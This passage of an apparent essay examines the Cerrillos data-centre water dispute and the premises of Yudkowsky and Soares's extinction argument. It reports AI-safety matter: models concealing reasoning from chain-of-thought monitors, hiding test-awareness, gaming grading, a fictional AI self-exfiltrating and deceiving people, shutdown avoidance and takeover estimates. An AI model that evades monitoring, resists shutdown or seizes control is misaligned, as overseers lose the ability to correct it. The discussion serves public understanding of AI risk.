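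Pumping from private wells could still have harmed the town. The wells would have drawn on the Santiago Central aquifer, which supplies much of the city's population. In November 2019 the authorities had banned new water rights there because demand exceeded supply.

On 31 January 2020 Chile's water authority wrote that it could not rule out serious harm from the 60-centimetre fall in the water level that Google's model predicted. A week later, after the environmental service asked for clarification, the authority changed its mind. It reasoned that the earlier holders of Google's water rights had paid no fee for leaving them unused, so they had presumably been pumping, and Google's pumping would make no difference. The court found this contradictory and poorly supported. In February 2024 it annulled part of the approval and ordered regulators to consider how climate change would affect the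 aquifer.

By then Google had proposed cooling the centre with air, so the municipality had dropped its case. The other residents withdrew too, except Claudia Fuentes Lizama, who carried on and won. In September 2024 Google said it would rework the $200 million project from scratch, according to Reuters' *Google takes Chile data center plans back to square one* (2024). The project returned in 2026.

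### The factor of a thousand

A flow of 169 litres a second comes to 5,329,584,000 litres a year. In the book's endnotes, Hao divided this by 5,097,946 litres, which she understood to be the amount households in Cerrillos used in 2019. The result was 1,045, so the book said that the centre could use "more than one thousand times" as much water as the whole population.

The town's annual figure is too low to be in litres. It would give each of the town's 88,000 people 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass of water, for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet. The blogger Andy Masley made this check in November 2025 in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, which points out that the average Chilean gets about 180 litres a day from the municipal supply. If the figure is in cubic metres (1,000 litres each), each person uses a normal 159 litres a day, and the data centre's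 maximum is 1.045 times what the town's households use.

Readers could also catch the error by comparing figures within the same chapter. Hao writes that a Google data centre planned in Uruguay would have used two million gallons of water a day, as much as 55,000 people. The Cerrillos maximum was about twice that amount, but by the book's arithmetic it equalled the water use of about 92 million people, more than four times Chile's population.

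Hao had doubted the number before she published it, and she and Masley discussed where it came from in the comments under the post. The local water utility had supplied the figures in answer to a freedom-of-information request that asked for litres. Hao had a Chilean colleague ask the utility whether they were really in cubic metres, but it never replied. She kept the figures after Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute vouched for them, though a one-minute calculation would have been a better check.

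Hao (2025) published a correction on 17 December, about a month after the exchange. She confirmed that the utility's document had used the wrong unit, thanked Masley and took full responsibility. She changed the sentence to say that the centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Masley praised her for the correction.

Other reports about Cerrillos also contain questionable numbers. Semafor put the centre's planned use at 7.6 million litres a day, but 169 litres a second is 14.6 million litres a day. The lower figure matches the Uruguayan project, so somebody may have mixed up the two projects.

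### How much water the centre would have used

Masley also objected that 169 litres a second was a maximum. When a company applies for water, he argues, it asks for enough to cover the hottest days with every server running, because getting more later is harder. He compared Cerrillos with Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which had a similar limit and used about a fifth of it, 275 million gallons, in a year. From this he guessed that Cerrillos would have used around one million gallons a day.

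His own conversion to litres contains a mistake. A million gallons a day is about 3.8 million litres, or 1.387 billion litres over 365 days, but the post gives 1.767 billion. The mistake works against his argument because it overstates the centre's water use.

| Assumption | Litres a year | Compared with household use in Cerrillos | Compared with the whole municipal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maximum, all year round | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
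| Masley's estimate as published | 1.77 billion | 35% | 3.3% |
| Masley's estimate, recalculated | 1.39 billion | 27% | 2.6% |
| Same use as The Dalles | 1.04 billion | 20% | 1.9% |

The municipal system in the last column serves about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and its neighbours. Masley concluded that the centre would raise the system's demand by 3%, as much water as 19,500 residents use. The recalculated figure is 2.6%, or about 16,600 residents, so his conclusion still holds. But this comparison, like Hao's, gives only a sense of scale, because the centre would have used its own wells.

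The Dalles, a single site in Oregon, is weak evidence about a data centre in Santiago. Masley says The Dalles is hotter than Santiago, but the temperatures he gives (88°F and 71°F) look like an average daytime high for The Dalles and an average over day and night for Santiago. Still, other evidence supports his main point. He says Google's data centre in Iowa uses more water than any other in the world, at about a billion gallons a year. Cerrillos would have used 40% more than that if it had run at its limit all year. According to BNamericas' *Google's water consumption at Chile datacenters rose in 2023*, Google's existing operations in Chile used less water in 2023 than one golf course.

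Hao kept the maximum in her corrected text because the centre did not exist and scientists have not agreed on how much to discount such a figure, so any lower number would be a guess. Companies can also ask for more water later. In Aragón, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the water allowance of three existing data centres by 48%, citing hotter weather. That is a good reply to Masley's claim that no data centre regularly uses its full allowance, because a company using only a fifth of its allowance would have little reason to ask for more.

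But readers cannot tell from "could use" that the number is a maximum, and a few more words would have made this clear. The maximum is the right figure for a regulator deciding whether an overdrawn aquifer can support another user for 28 years, the planned life of the centre. The court likewise wrote that the aquifer's condition called for assessing the worst case. Readers who want to know how much water the centre would use in an ordinary year need an estimate like Masley's, which is between a fifth and a little over a quarter of what the town's households use.

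### Withdrawal and consumption

The book also said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, half of what the United Kingdom consumes. Hao took the figure from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a study by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and others. But the researchers projected withdrawal, which is all the water people take from a river, lake or aquifer. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates.

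| Projection for AI worldwide in 2027 | Cubic metres | US gallons |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 4.2 to 6.6 billion | 1.1 to 1.7 trillion |
| Consumption | 0.38 to 0.60 billion | 100 to 158 billion |

Consumption is about 9% of withdrawal because most of the water goes through power stations. Many of them take in river water for cooling and return most of it, though usually warmer.

Hao's original paragraph also gave the impression that all this water was drinkable. Masley estimates that only about 3% of it would be, but he is less clear about how he got that figure. He writes that about 15% of AI's water consumption happens inside data centres, which is an American average, but he also quotes a global projection of 150 to 280 billion litres, which is closer to 40% or 50% of the total. With either figure, the drinkable water is at most a few percent of the number Hao printed.

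Her correction replaced "consume" with "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity. The paragraph is now accurate, but it still gives only the larger figure, and most readers will not guess that about nine-tenths of the water is returned. The projection is also old, and Masley thinks it overstates the water used to generate electricity because it counts evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs without crediting the rain they collect.

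The distinction does not help Google much in Cerrillos. Its water rights were consumptive under Chilean law, which means the holder does not have to return the water, and cooling towers work by evaporating it.

### Local shortages

A global total for water use is a poor guide to whether one town will run short. Hao cites a study that found that a fifth of American data centres drew water from moderately or highly stressed sources even before the boom in generative AI. Masley accepts the finding but disagrees with Hao about how much harm this water use does.

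While OpenAI was training GPT-4 in Iowa, Microsoft's data centres there used about 11.5 million gallons in a month, or 6% of the water in the local district. Masley calculates that this would water 14 acres of Iowa corn. Both figures are right, but the district's 6% is more useful for managing the local water supply, and the comparison with corn is more useful for judging whether AI wastes water.

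Masley cites an estimate that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, would use 905 million gallons of water in 2025. That is 0.12% of the county's water, while golf courses use nearly 4%. He says data centres bring in about 50 times as much tax per gallon as golf courses. He has not found anywhere in the United States where the normal operation of a data centre has reduced people's access to water, and none of the American examples he quotes from Hao's book describes such a place.

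That is a strong reply to the idea that AI is using up America's water, but a weaker one in Santiago, where the authorities had already concluded that users held rights to more groundwater than the aquifer could supply. A county-wide average can also hide a shortage in one district.

In Uruguay, the problem was partly secrecy. The environment ministry treated the water figures for Google's planned centre as confidential, and Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, had to sue to get them. He won in March 2023, during a drought that soon left many people in Montevideo with salty tap water. The two million gallons a day came to about 1.5% of the city system's supply, though Masley thinks actual use would have been nearer 0.3%. Later that year Google switched to a design without water cooling and cut the project to a third of its size. Google gave up water cooling in both Chile and Uruguay after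 local people objected, so it evidently had other ways to cool its servers.

### Electricity and the companies' pledges

Cooling a data centre with air instead of evaporating water uses more electricity. Air-cooled machines work like a large household air conditioner, with fans that blow outside air over hot coils. Saving water at the data centre can therefore mean burning more fuel, and using more water, at a power station.

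AI's growth is easiest to see in its electricity use. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026) puts their 2025 use at about 485 terawatt-hours, so the total would roughly double in five years. The agency attributes about three-quarters of the increase to AI. That is nearly 390 terawatt-hours, more than the United Kingdom uses in a year.

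Data centres would still use only around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and companies will not build everything they have planned because chips, power equipment and grid connections are in short supply. But the demand is concentrated in a few places, such as Northern Virginia and Texas, where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support. Fear of higher electricity bills is one reason American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot on them in November 2026.

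The growth has made the companies' climate pledges harder to keep. Google aims to reach net zero emissions by 2030 by cutting most of its greenhouse gas emissions and removing as much as it still emits. According to its 2025 environmental report, its 2024 emissions were 51% above their 2019 level. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030. According to its 2025 report, its emissions had risen by 23.4% since 2020. Neither company has broken its pledge, because the deadline has not passed, but both were moving away from their targets.

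Google is doing better on its water pledge, which is to replenish, by 2030, 120% of the fresh water it consumes, through projects such as restoring wetlands. BNamericas reports that Google replenished 6% in 2022 and 18% in 2023, and Google's own figure for 2024 was 64%. This progress does not necessarily help the people near a data centre, though, because restoring a wetland in one river basin does not refill an aquifer in another.

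### The project's return

Chile had 36 working data centres and another 34 planned by October 2026, most of them on the edges of Santiago, according to *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026). One of the planned centres is in Cerrillos, where Google's new design uses air cooling, so the figure of 169 litres of water a second no longer applies.

Chilean law never required an environmental review of data centres as such. The first Cerrillos project needed one because of its high-voltage power line. *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (Roa Núñez, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the government changed the rules on power lines and raised to 1,000 tonnes the amount of fuel a site can store without a review. In August a group of organisations asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation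 from Chile. On 19 October the environmental service decided that Google's new centre did not need a review. According to *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (OhMyGeek!, 2026), this was because its 44 diesel engines would serve only as back-up power.

MOSACAT now objects mainly to noise, heat and the risk of diesel leaking into the aquifer, according to El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026). The group still warns about water, but it needs new evidence for that complaint because the cooling towers are gone.

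Hao's claim that AI companies are taking a huge share of people's drinking water is wrong, both in Chile and worldwide, but her criticism of how governments approve these projects is justified. Chilean regulators approved a large new user of an overdrawn aquifer without properly examining the risk, and Uruguay's government hid the figures. Governments share the blame with Google, which complicates her comparison of AI companies to empires, since an elected Chilean government chose to relax its own rules.

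MOSACAT could find the 169-litre figure in 2019 only because Google had to submit its plans for review. The new version is exempt, so the group has asked the regional government to pay for an independent study of how the project would affect Cerrillos.

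## The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

Contracts, court files and water permits can settle most of the disputes over wages, books and data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares predict something that has never happened, so no document can settle whether they are right. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* thought that this was nonetheless the only question about the book that mattered. Their case comes down to six premises:

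1. Engineers grow an AI and do not craft it, so nobody can read its goals or set them.
2. Training an AI to succeed produces a system that acts as if it wants things.
3. Those wants will almost certainly differ from ours.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. It would have reason to take the resources people need to live.
6. Humanity gets only one attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, but hard to predict where each molecule will end up. Similarly, people could foresee flying machines and nuclear weapons because physics allowed both, but they were bad at guessing the dates. Yudkowsky and Soares consider extinction an easy call. They consider how and when it would happen hard calls, and don't claim to know either. A flaw in their fictional scenario therefore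 doesn't refute their prediction of extinction.

But a prediction is easy only for someone who understands the process. People have seen ice melt many times but have never seen a superintelligence act. This is roughly why Adam Becker found the book unscientific.

### 1. Nobody can read or set an AI's goals

Few people in the industry dispute this, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that generative AI is opaque in a way that ordinary software is not. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, have been trying to end this opacity, but it is unclear how long it will last.

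For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because Anthropic increasingly needed such research to explain its models' misbehaviour and catch it early. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and co-authors, 2025).

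Anthropic also shifted because an easier method, reading the reasoning that models usually write out before they answer, is becoming less effective. Companies check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

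Research on translating a model's internal activity into English is more encouraging. A model turns words into long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to activity in a brain. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe activations in English and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used this method and found cases where the model's activations represented being in a test but its written output didn't mention it.

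The training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent one can still be wrong. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

Some researchers think the picture of an unreadable mass of numbers is out of date. A model's numbers form neurons, small units that each respond to some pattern. In 2023 an OpenAI project could make sense of only about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure, and many seemed to do several unrelated jobs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started that project, now blames those results on poor tools and older designs. A neuron can send a positive or a negative signal, and he counts the two separately as "neuron poles". He estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles have one main job and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

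Cammarata works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and he says the figure is rough and depends on what counts as a single job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will fire. Some support comes from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

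If these results hold up, the claim that "nobody can read it" is too strong. But someone who knows what every neuron responds to may still not know what the whole model will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares admire interpretability researchers, but they point out that, whatever the state of the research, seeing a dangerous thought is different from knowing how to remove it. A company that trains a model until its monitoring tools stop detecting dangerous thoughts may only have taught the model to think in ways the tools don't detect.

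Collier's more awkward objection is that the authors do not seem to need this premise. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that engineers would craft AI by hand, yet he reached the same conclusion because he expected an AI's values to change drastically as it improved itself. If that argument works, the conclusion does not depend on how companies build today's models. If the conclusion depends on the newer argument instead, progress in interpreting and steering today's models should make the authors less worried, and there is little sign that it does.

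### 2. Training for success produces something like wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require an AI to be conscious. They say an AI "wants" something if assuming so helps predict what it will do. For example, the chess program Stockfish, which no human can beat, protects its queen, sets traps and recovers from setbacks. An opponent who assumes that it wants to win will predict its play much better than one who doesn't, even though nobody thinks it has feelings about its queen.

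They think this behaviour appears without anybody intending it. A company trains a model by rewarding it for solving thousands of hard problems. The model scores better when it looks for a way round an obstacle than when it gives up at the first one, so training strengthens whatever numbers in the model produced that persistence. After training on enough different problems, the model has a general habit of getting round obstacles.

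Stockfish is also a good example for the other side. It plays relentlessly to win at chess but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the computer. A system can pursue a goal hard within a task without having goals about the world outside it, and a company might manage to build only systems like that.

The authors would say that Stockfish doesn't try to avoid being unplugged because it has no information about anything except chess. A system that understands computers and people can recognise being switched off as an obstacle to finishing its work. Companies are also trying to build the kind of AI that worries the authors. Collier, writing in 2025, thought that AI systems still struggled with long-term plans, but added that every major AI company had made such planning an explicit goal. Since then, models in tests have broken into outside companies' systems, so there are now real cases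 of AI treating a barrier as an obstacle.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and invented its method of training models on human preferences, has a narrower version of this worry. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports on the lectures Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His concern doesn't depend on a theory of what it means for a model to want something, but it leaves open whether a model that cheats on a test would also try to seize a power station.

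### 3. The wants would differ from ours

The main evidence for this premise is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored traits solely because they helped our ancestors pass on more copies of their genes. Those who enjoyed sugar and fat took in more energy and had more children, so people came to love sweetness rather than energy or genes. When they became clever enough to make new things, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains almost no usable energy, and contraception, which lets them have sex without passing on their genes. An alien who knew only that selection favored passing on genes could hardly have predicted either.

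Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same sequence in AI. Training rewards good behaviour, and the AI acquires drives that happen to accompany it. Later the AI becomes capable enough to satisfy those drives in ways that training never offered, and they no longer lead to good behaviour. They imagine a chatbot that learns to seek delighted users and ends up preferring artificial conversation partners, which are easier to delight. They argue that very few of the possible outcomes include flourishing people, and they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that training would hit one.

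That last step is the weakest in the book. Companies start from human writing, which is full of human values, and then train the model towards behaviour people approve of, so its goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Unlike natural selection, engineers have foresight and can test a model, notice a fault and train it again. Collier points out that the failures so far have not looked alien. Chatbots flatter people, for example, because flattery keeps users coming back. The book's example of a strange AI is "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage in 2023, but jealousy is a very human motive. She adds that companies have since made that sort of hostility very rare, in a product that had 700 million weekly users when she wrote.

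The authors answer, first, that predicting what people write requires knowing their values but not sharing them, just as an actor can play a murderer. Second, they argue that methods that work on a weak model may fail on one that can plan, act alone and recognise a test. Collier agrees with the second answer, but she objects that the authors present Sydney as evidence about the future and leave out the evidence that companies largely fixed the problem.

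Evolution shows that a process can reward one thing and produce a creature that pursues another, but it is weaker evidence of how far apart the two will be. Most people still love their children, which is close to what natural selection rewarded, and an AI that differed from its makers' intentions by that much might be troubling but survivable. The authors' argument holds only if the gap is wide, or if even a small gap is fatal once the AI is powerful enough.

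### 4. A superintelligence would win

The book returns to the example of Stockfish. Predicting its moves is hard because a person who could do so would play chess as well as Stockfish does, but it is easy to predict that the person will lose. The book also asks readers to imagine an Aztec soldier watching a Spanish ship arrive. The soldier could not have guessed that the strangers had guns, because he lacked the knowledge that made guns possible, and his inability to imagine them did not protect him.

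Three chapters describe one way humanity might lose. An AI called Sable copies itself out of the company that made it, obtains money, works through people who don't know whom they are serving, and helps cause a pandemic. People desperate for treatments then give it more computers. The book presents this as an illustration because, by its own account, the actual method is hard to predict. Collier finds parts of the scenario plausible but is less convinced by its diamond-strong molecular machines.

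Becker objects to the argument's definition of intelligence as skill at predicting and steering the world. He says this is not one skill. Someone can be brilliant in one field and hopeless in another, so more computing power need not produce a mind that is better at everything. The comparison with chess also makes the AI's chances look too good, because chess players start with equal pieces and see the whole board, whereas humanity would start with the power stations, the factories and the armies. An ordinary club player can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen and rooks. Inventing a weapon also takes experiments, and the chemistry takes the same time however fast the inventor thinks.

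Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity will not keep its advantage in resources for long, because companies and governments are giving AI systems access to money, code and machinery as fast as they can. An AI could also hire or deceive people to do what it could not do itself. Christiano similarly argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

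This premise is close to true by definition, because strategy and persuasion are among the mental tasks at which a superintelligence would beat the best humans. Becker's objection is stronger as a doubt about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but a company that shares it has no reason to announce superintelligence as its goal.

### 5. It would take what people need

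The authors do not expect the AI to hate anyone. They write that keeping humanity alive and thriving would not be the "most efficient way to fulfill strange alien purposes". They compare the AI's indifference to human survival to the way people build houses without caring whether the number of stones is prime. Almost any large goal benefits from more energy and material, and an AI that kept building power plants and factories would eventually make the Earth too hot or too crowded for people, without ever choosing to kill them.

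The book considers several reasons an AI might keep people alive: it might find them useful, trade with them, keep them as pets, or not care enough to kill them. Collier finds some of the book's answers convincing and others less so.

A better objection is that an AI could spare humanity by giving up almost nothing. The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the AI would have the rest of the solar system to use. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answered with the example of Bernard Arnault, who was then worth about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune is $77, but he would not send $77 to a stranger who asked for it. The rich do not give away even tiny sums unless they care at least a little about the person or the cause.

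But Arnault might well give $77 to save someone's life, and Christiano disagrees with Soares on this point. In their online debates, he has argued that an AI needs only a trace of concern for existing creatures, perhaps absorbed from human writing, to leave them something. If so, people could lose control of the world and survive. But *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying in Toronto that it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable.

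Gary Marcus, who advised people in the *Times Literary Supplement* to read the book "with an immense amount of salt", doubts extinction for a different reason. He has argued elsewhere that humans are hard to wipe out because they are so widespread, genetically varied and resourceful. That is a good argument about a virus or a war, which might miss some islands, but a much weaker one about an opponent that could keep looking for survivors or change the whole planet's climate.

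### 6. There is only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers will not be able to make superintelligence safe by learning from failure, as they normally do. Aircraft became safer because investigators found out why earlier ones crashed. While an AI is too weak to take over, its makers can likewise study it and correct their mistakes. Once it is strong enough, a serious mistake would leave nobody alive to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground as much as they like but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

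Collier thinks this premise depends on a claim the book barely defends, that AI will jump quickly from less capable than people to far more capable. This claim, known as fast takeoff, gets two sentences in the introduction. If progress is continuous, each model resembles the one before, and researchers can learn from a slightly dangerous system before anyone builds a very dangerous one. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario she considers relatively extreme, has several competing AIs that become more power-seeking over years and give people plenty of chances to catch them. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between a village idiot's level and Einstein's, but it has spent years there.

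Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the abbreviation is of the book's title) also replied to her. Its author, Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, thought some other critics had kept better sight of the big picture. The case for Yudkowsky's answer is that even slow progress includes a first moment when AI systems could defeat humans if they tried. Everything people learn before then comes from systems too weak to win. Those systems may behave well only because they would lose a fight, and this may look just the same as good behavior that their makers succeeded in giving them.

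That is a real difficulty, but it does not make earlier experience worthless. Engineers who land a probe on Mars at the first attempt have usually learned a lot from other probes. The events of 2026 also support Collier, at least on the narrow question of whether there will be warnings, because models misbehaved openly and people survived and could investigate. Her argument also depends on companies heeding such warnings, which is a separate question.

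### The companies' plans

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies talk about controlling superintelligence more confidently than their knowledge justifies. Elon Musk has proposed building an AI that cares above all about the truth, on the theory that it would keep people around because they are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to make an AI care about truth, and that an AI that did might find many things more interesting than people. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would already have to be very capable, so its makers would have to trust it before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

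They write that people with such plans sound like alchemists proclaiming "their grand philosophical principles about how to turn lead into gold". Collier replies that real alchemists wrote very specific instructions. She thinks the optimists take the problem no less seriously but have different beliefs about how AI will progress. The blog post *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the book lacks a detailed account of why current safety work is likely to fail, which the blogger had hoped to find.

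The companies' own experts have since come close to conceding the book's point about plans. Evan Hubinger, for example, has admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that better grading of models will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He describes a hope that AI systems will work out the answer while they are rapidly improving one another. The book calls a very similar plan alchemy. But several approaches together may do better than any one of them, and the lack of a good plan so far does not show that no plan could work.

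Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who takes the danger seriously, identifies this gap in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He writes that the book often argues for a limited claim, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and he has a good deal of sympathy for it. But he has "a huge problem" with the way the book sometimes slides into stating or implying the claim in its title, which has no such limit. Defending that broader claim also requires showing that nobody will find much better techniques in time, and Shlegeris considers the available arguments for this dubious.

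### Multiplying the premises

Suppose a reader grants the first premise, since even the companies admit they cannot reliably set a model's goals, and thinks each of the other five is probably true. If the five are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true tells the reader nothing about the rest, the chance that all of them hold is the five probabilities multiplied together:

| Chance of each premise | Chance that all five hold |
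|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |

A reader can find every step of the argument very likely and still be far from the certainty in the title. If each step is 90% likely, the conclusion is only a little more likely than not. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires 99% confidence in each step, which is more than most people have in any forecast about a technology that does not exist.

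The premises are not independent, though, so the table's figures are too low. If a superintelligence would easily defeat humanity, a mistake is more likely to be final, so the fourth premise makes the sixth more probable. Better methods for setting goals would undermine both the third premise and the sixth, because a first attempt is less dangerous when the method works. The right calculation multiplies the probability of each premise given that the earlier ones are true. In the extreme case, where five premises at 60% are either all true or all false, their combined probability is 60%, rather than the 8% they would have if they were independent.

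Yudkowsky has warned against this kind of arithmetic, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, because it can make almost any claim look unlikely if the claim is split into enough steps. His example was Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2%. But a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than Silver assumed, and so has a better than 50% chance of clearing the fifth.

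The table also leaves out other routes to disaster. An AI could take control but let people live, in which case the fifth premise would fail and the book would be wrong about extinction. People could also use a powerful AI to kill on a vast scale. The multiplication is therefore most useful for finding where two people disagree. Someone at 8% and someone at 59% can compare their estimates for each premise and see which accounts for most of the difference. It will often be the third or the sixth.

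### What experts estimate

By late 2026, some people close to the companies were giving estimates of AI takeover risk that would have sounded eccentric a few years earlier. Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the chance over three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

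He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. The two estimates cover different outcomes and periods, and neither man arrived at his by counting past cases.

| Estimate by | Event | Period | Chance |
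|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | one year | about 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if companies take no proactive steps | three years | near 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | ten years | more than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | no date | 5% (median) |

Constantin reports that Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. If a takeover in that time would require superintelligence, his figures imply a chance of around 30%, or somewhat higher, that humanity loses control once someone builds it. That is alarming, but far below what the book's title implies, even though Christiano expects superintelligence soon and thinks nobody has a reliable way to control it.

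Large surveys of researchers give lower figures, but they are older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI. A disaster with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster with any cause, so these answers depend heavily on the wording. They show that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but they are weak evidence of how likely such a disaster is.

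Competitive forecasters have been less alarmed. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecaster with an excellent record put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The same forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Their underestimate of AI's progress is a reason to trust their low extinction figure less, though it does not prove that they underestimated the danger.

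Experts who work for AI companies may have an interest in making their product sound powerful, and those who chose to work on safety were probably more worried than average to begin with. But some evidence points the other way. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than in private. In its August 2026 safety report, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing research on its own as low, but it was less confident than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration".

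### How much certainty caution needs

With their title, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superhuman AI would certainly kill everyone, which is false if the chance is 50%. But people would refuse to board an aircraft with even a 5% chance of crashing, without needing proof that it would crash. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. American nuclear regulators have long used a benchmark of one serious accident to a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation, and such an accident would kill far fewer people. Every estimate in the table is far above the risk a regulator would accept from another industry.

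In *New Scientist*, Jacob Aron called the argument "fatally flawed" and thought people would do better to work on problems of science fact, such as climate change. A flaw in one premise defeats the claim that everyone will certainly die, but it does not bring the probability down to nearly zero, and Aron's advice about priorities makes sense only if that probability is very low.

However, a modest probability of extinction isn't enough to determine the best policy. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% might want to stop, or might want a careful company to stay in front and keep looking for a solution, as Anthropic argues. Delay could also do harm, if AI would have cured diseases in the meantime. The authors' near-certainty matters because at 95%, almost any sacrifice is justified to prevent superintelligence, including the worldwide halt they propose. At 10%, the decision depends on how much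 harm the halt would do, how likely it is to hold, and whether researchers would use the extra time to reduce the risk.

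## Three failures of AI systems, read by both kinds of critic

Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in advance, but AI systems have already done things their makers did not want, and both kinds of critic can cite these failures. Some come from careless deployment, when a company releases or tests a system without precautions it could have taken. Others come from weak control over learned behaviour, when a company trains or instructs a system to act one way and it acts another. A third possible cause is that a system has goals hostile to people. Much of Hao's argument depends only on showing carelessness. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that control is weak and give a reason to think this would become lethal in a more capable system.

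### Grok praises Hitler

Elon Musk promised that his company xAI would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Its chatbot, Grok, answers people in public on his social network, X. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions a company puts before every conversation. It promised to review such changes, publish the prompts and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

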